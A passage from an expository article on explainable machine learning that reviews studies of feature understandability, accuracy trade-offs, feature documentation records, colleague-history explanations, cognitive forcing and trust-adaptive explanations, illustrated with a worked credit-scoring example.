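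The questionnaire also can't detect a misunderstanding. If the shop from earlier described its sum of session averages as total spending, people would probably say they understood the feature well, because the false description is clear. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people think they understand. A practitioner could add a question with a right answer, such as whether the feature's value changes if a customer buys the same items in fewer visits. Anyone who believed the description would wrongly answer no.

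### Five features that people understand

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the questionnaire to choose features for two models. One predicts which of a telecoms company's customers will switch to a competitor, and the other uses body measurements and blood tests to predict who smokes. About 30 people rated each feature.

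The researchers ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest. They kept the top features, stopping where usefulness levelled off, which left nine for telecoms and eight for smoking. From each shortlist, they chose the five that people understood best. For comparison, they also trained models on the five most informative features, whether or not people understood them.

| Model | Five most informative | Five most understandable on the shortlist |
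|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Tenure, online backup, online security, technical support, contract | Internet service, total charges, monthly charges, technical support, contract |
| Smoking | GTP (a liver enzyme), creatinine (a waste product in the blood), height, gender, haemoglobin | Age, weight, height, gender, haemoglobin |

Only two of the five smoking features changed. Any two sets of five features chosen from a shortlist of eight share at least two, so this method can't change the model much.

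People may have given some features low scores because of their names. "Tenure", for example, presumably means how long someone has been a customer, which is easy to understand. "Hearing (right)" also got a low score, perhaps because of its units. Practitioners should therefore improve the labels before asking anyone to rate the features, or they may discard a useful feature only because it was poorly named.

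Practitioners should also shorten the list of machine-generated features before asking people to rate them. If each feature needs ratings from 30 people and nobody rates more than ten features, a list of 800 requires 2,400 people, while a shortlist of nine requires only 30.

### What understandable features cost

Rossberg and colleagues conclude that understandable features come "at minimal cost to classification performance". They measured performance with balanced accuracy, which for the smoking model is the average of the percentage of smokers and the percentage of non-smokers it correctly identifies. The telecoms model scored 75.25% with the understandable features and 75.35% with the most informative ones. The smoking model did slightly better with the understandable features, scoring 75.54% compared with 75.40%.

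But both sets had only five features, a limit the researchers chose to keep explanations short. They also trained models on all the features, to check that their results did not depend on how they had split the data. The telecoms model scored 73.3% with all 19 features, so the limit does not seem to have lowered its score, but the smoking model did much better with all 24.

| Smoking model | Balanced accuracy | Smokers missed, per 100 | Non-smokers wrongly flagged, per 100 |
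|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 features | 83.1% | 13 | 21 |
| Five most informative | 75.40% | 5 | 45 |
| Five most understandable | 75.54% | 5 | 44 |

The last column follows from the paper's other figures. For example, the model with understandable features correctly identified 95.11% of smokers, and its average accuracy across smokers and non-smokers was 75.54%, so it must have correctly identified 55.97% of non-smokers. An insurer that used this model to decide whom to question about smoking would wrongly question about 440 of every 1,000 non-smokers, compared with about 210 if it used the model with all the features.

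The researchers tuned the settings of the five-feature models but not those of the full ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Tuning would probably have improved the full smoking model, though, and widened the gap. In this study, choosing understandable features instead of informative ones barely reduced performance, while using only five features reduced the smoking model's performance by more than seven percentage points.

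The practitioner could keep the explanation short without using a small model by training on all 24 features and showing people only the five largest contributions. Rossberg and colleagues considered showing only the understandable features after training, but warned that this makes the explanation less authentic because it may leave out features that mattered. With a line such as "19 other measurements together added 3 points", readers would at least know that something is missing and how much it matters.

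This study included no machine-generated features, so it can't show how much accuracy practitioners lose by discarding them. Most language-model features produce small gains, which suggests that the loss is usually small.

### Familiar features can be cruder

Replacing GTP and creatinine with age and weight may have made the smoking model less reliable in ways the accuracy figures do not show. Blood tests measure what is happening in a person's body, while age is useful mainly because some age groups smoke more than others. Smoking habits differ between countries and generations, so a pattern based on age could easily fail in another population.

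The blood tests are also indirect evidence of smoking. GTP, for example, rises with heavy drinking and may predict smoking partly because many heavy drinkers smoke. So it is unclear which model would do better in another country. Rossberg and colleagues found that both did equally well on people from the same dataset. A practitioner could compare them on records from another clinic or a later year.

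Height is easy to understand, but few people could say why it should be evidence that someone smokes. The model may use it because men tend to be taller and, in these data, smoke more. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, height is understandable without being meaningful. A tall non-smoker who is told that the model flagged him partly because of his height will understand the explanation but have good reason to object to it.

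### Which explanations people preferred

Rossberg and colleagues generated a short text for each prediction. According to one, a customer would probably leave because of a month-to-month contract, fibre-optic internet, no technical support and above-average monthly charges, although the customer's below-average total charges made this less likely.

Sixty people saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction, one from each model, and chose the explanation they understood better. They chose the one with understandable features in 185 of 300 telecoms comparisons and 200 of 300 smoking comparisons. After accounting for differences between participants, the estimated probability of this choice was 64.5% for telecoms and 71.5% for smoking, both significantly higher than 50%.

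Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50. The understandable versions scored 1.03 points higher for telecoms and 0.08 points higher for smoking, but neither difference was significant. For smoking, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.80 points worse to 0.97 points better, so a large improvement is unlikely. Both versions scored around 30, the middle of the scale.

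These results are compatible. When two explanations are shown side by side and the main difference is that one mentions age and the other GTP, people can easily say which is clearer, even if it is only slightly clearer. People who see only one explanation have nothing to compare it with. Managers and customers usually see only one, so the ratings are probably a better guide to how much they would benefit.

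Neither test measured whether anyone understood the model correctly. The researchers suggest that future studies measure this by asking participants to predict, for example, how a customer's result would change if the customer signed a two-year contract.

### A complete record of one feature

Sometimes an obscure feature improves a model enough that the practitioner wants to keep it. They then need to explain what the feature measures, how the software computes it and why it should matter, and to provide evidence that it works. The table shows a possible record for the shop's sum of session averages, with invented test results and approvals.

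| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Plain name | Typical purchase per visit, added up over the past year's visits |
| Formula | Average the purchases within each visit, then add up the averages |
| Source columns | Customer number, visit number, purchase amount, date |
| Worked value | Five visits with averages of $100, $150, $200, $80 and $120 give 650. The average customer has 530. |
| Reason it should matter | People who often buy expensive items may have several bills to pay at once. The practitioner thought of this after seeing the scores, and nobody has tested it. |
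| Effect on the score | 0.05 points per dollar, so 650 adds 6 points compared with the average customer |
| Measured contribution | The shop tested the model on 2,000 recent customers. Of the 200 with the highest scores, 64 missed a payment. Without the feature, it was 60. With total spending instead, it was 62. |
| Known failures | The value doubles if the website splits each visit into two. New customers have had less time to make visits. Customers can lower the value by buying everything in one visit. |
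| Origin | Software generated it, and the practitioner chose it from 300 candidates |
| Approval | The practitioner checked the code and the worked value on 3 March. The credit manager approved it on 10 March for six months, or until the website changes. |

The record covers much of what practitioners in the medal study asked for. A language model could draft most of the record, as long as the practitioner checks the draft against the code.

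Writing out the calculation can lead to a better explanation. The customer's five visits average $130, and 5 × 130 is also 650, so the feature is the number of visits multiplied by the typical purchase per visit. This is much easier to think about than a sum of averages, and it suggests two simpler features that the practitioner could try separately.

After seeing the measured contribution, the manager may decide not to use the feature at all. If a missed payment costs the shop $150 and the shop refuses credit to the 200 highest-scoring customers, the feature saves $600 for every 2,000 customers by identifying four more people who would have missed a payment. But total spending already saves $300 of that. Identifying the other two customers could easily be luck, and total spending doesn't depend on how the website counts visits, so many managers would reasonably choose total spending.

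### Three people read the record

The practitioner needs the whole record, but a manager or customer can use a shorter version.

| Reader | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | The full record, the code and the test data | Recalculate the 650, retrain without the feature, and set an alert for sudden changes in the number of visits |
| Manager | "Customers who visit often and buy expensive items have missed more payments. In our test, this feature identified two more of them than total spending did, which may be luck. It will fail if the website changes how it counts visits." | Approve the feature, choose total spending or ask for a larger test |
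| Customer | "Your risk score is 42, and the average is 20. Three late payments added 12 points. Your visits and purchases added 6, and having a fairly new account added 4. These are the five visits we counted." | Check the visits and payments, and report mistakes |

The customer's version lets them find errors that nobody at the shop would notice. For example, if somebody else made the $200 visit with a stolen password, removing that visit would lower the customer's score from 42 to 32.

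It also shows customers how to get a better score without becoming less risky. Suppose this customer bought one item on each visit. If they had bought all five in a single visit, they would have spent the same amount, but the feature's value would have been 130 instead of 650 and their score 16 instead of 42. The shop could prevent this by keeping the explanation vague, but then customers couldn't check it. It would be better to drop a feature that stops working once people understand it. Total spending is harder to manipulate, because customers can lower it only by spending less.

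### Showing what colleagues decided

The approval entry could also include what other people did with the feature. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea in *Expanding Explainability*, interviewing 29 people who used or developed AI systems. Each participant imagined selling software to a client, saw an AI's recommended price of $100 with an explanation, and then suggested a price. Next, they saw what three colleagues had done with the AI's earlier recommendations, when and why, and whether each sale had succeeded. One colleague, a director, had gone below cost to keep a customer.

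After reading this, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, while participants' average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. The client was imaginary, so nobody can say whether the lower prices were better. The study also had no comparison group, and Ehsan and colleagues describe it as developing the idea rather than evaluating it.

The participants' comments show how such a history can help justify a decision without making it more reliable. A cybersecurity analyst said that people are afraid of blindly following the machine and looking foolish, but feel safe if at least one other person has done something similar. The analyst said this "distributes the risk." It spreads the blame for a mistake, but the client is no better off if both people are wrong.

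Participants cared most about what had happened and why, and less about who had made the decision and when. A feature's record should therefore include results as well as approvals. A note saying "The marketing team dropped this feature in May because the website had changed" would be more useful to the shop's practitioner than the names of ten people who approved the feature.

Participants also worried about groupthink, privacy and having too many comments to read. Some suggested showing job titles instead of names. Busy people also have little reason to write comments for others. The shop could ask for one sentence whenever somebody approves or rejects a feature, since they have to record the decision anyway. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that developers can add this kind of information without changing the model.

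### Making people think before they accept

A manager may approve the record without reading it carefully. In the experiment on meals, Buçinca and colleagues used small obstacles to make people think about the AI's suggestion. The table shows how often participants correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

| | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
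| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Had to choose first, wait or click | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on these questions, and the obstacles did not significantly change overall accuracy. Participants also had to choose a substitute for the ingredient, and across both choices they followed the AI's mistakes 26% of the time with the obstacles and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

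The benefits also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got both choices right 11% of the time with the obstacles and 2% without them. For the others, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. However, both groups got better at identifying the ingredient.

The most useful of these obstacles for the shop is probably making people decide first. Before opening the record, the manager could write down whether they expect frequent visitors to miss more or fewer payments. That would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, and a surprising result would give them something specific to investigate.

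They shouldn't do this for every feature. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse. A manager who has to fill in a form for each of 300 features will probably stop thinking about the answers. It makes more sense to save the extra step for features that strongly affect people's scores or that nobody had thought of a reason for in advance.

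### Adapting the explanation to the reader's trust

Readers may need a reason to take a feature seriously or a reason to doubt it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving people whichever they needed. Doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms, and laypeople answered science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

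Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor initially disagreed with the AI.

The researchers then showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. Both made people's decisions more accurate. The approach also worked with a real language model. The table shows the results for laypeople who had initially disagreed with the model.

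| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct answer when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted a wrong answer when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decision was correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Always showing everyone a supporting explanation worked less well and made doctors' decisions less accurate. A ten-second pause helped people who trusted the AI too much. Telling distrustful people that "the AI is thinking" did not help, and the message was false because the AI did no extra work during the delay.

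A practitioner would find it hard to copy this method. The participants reported their trust after every problem, which managers are unlikely to do. Srinivasan and Thomason had limited success predicting trust from people's earlier decisions and results. Participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, while the shop may wait months to learn whether a customer pays.

The shop's software could also manipulate a sceptical manager by showing only the supporting reasons, which may win approval for a feature that the manager was right to doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people when a system models their trust. The shop could avoid manipulating managers by giving all of them both the reasons for using the feature and its known failures, and changing only the order. A manager who approves everything would see the failures first. The researchers did not test this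 version, so it might work less well than theirs.

### Saying that software made the feature

The record's origin entry identifies the feature as software-generated. In the medal study, an icon marked AI features, and Zhu and colleagues wondered whether it kept some practitioners from considering them fairly.

*Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) tested source labels on a similar task. Participants chose columns from an unfamiliar dataset for a business report and could ask for up to ten suggestions. Each participant either read that the suggestions came from an AI, a human expert or a group of analysts, or saw no source. In each case, seven of the ten suggestions were relevant.

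Before starting, participants thought less of suggestions with a named source than of those without one. Afterwards, participants whose suggestions were labeled as coming from AI reported more benefit, such as greater confidence, but also more regret about relying on them. The label changed how people felt about the suggestions even though their quality was the same.

An AI label may affect opinions more than decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower if it was labeled as coming from AI, but relied on it just as much and were equally accurate. If practitioners behave the same way, hiding the label would raise their ratings of AI-generated features without changing which ones they use.

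The shop has a good reason to record where the feature came from. The manager may ask, and would trust the rest of the record less after learning that the practitioner had hidden the answer. But the shop can list the origin after the formula and the test results, so that people can judge the feature before they learn what made it.

Telling a manager how many candidate features were tried is also more useful than saying "AI", because a long search will turn up some features that look good by luck. A manager who reads "chosen from 300 candidates" has a reason to ask whether the practitioner tested the feature on customers whose data wasn't used to choose it. The same applies if a person tried the 300 features by hand.
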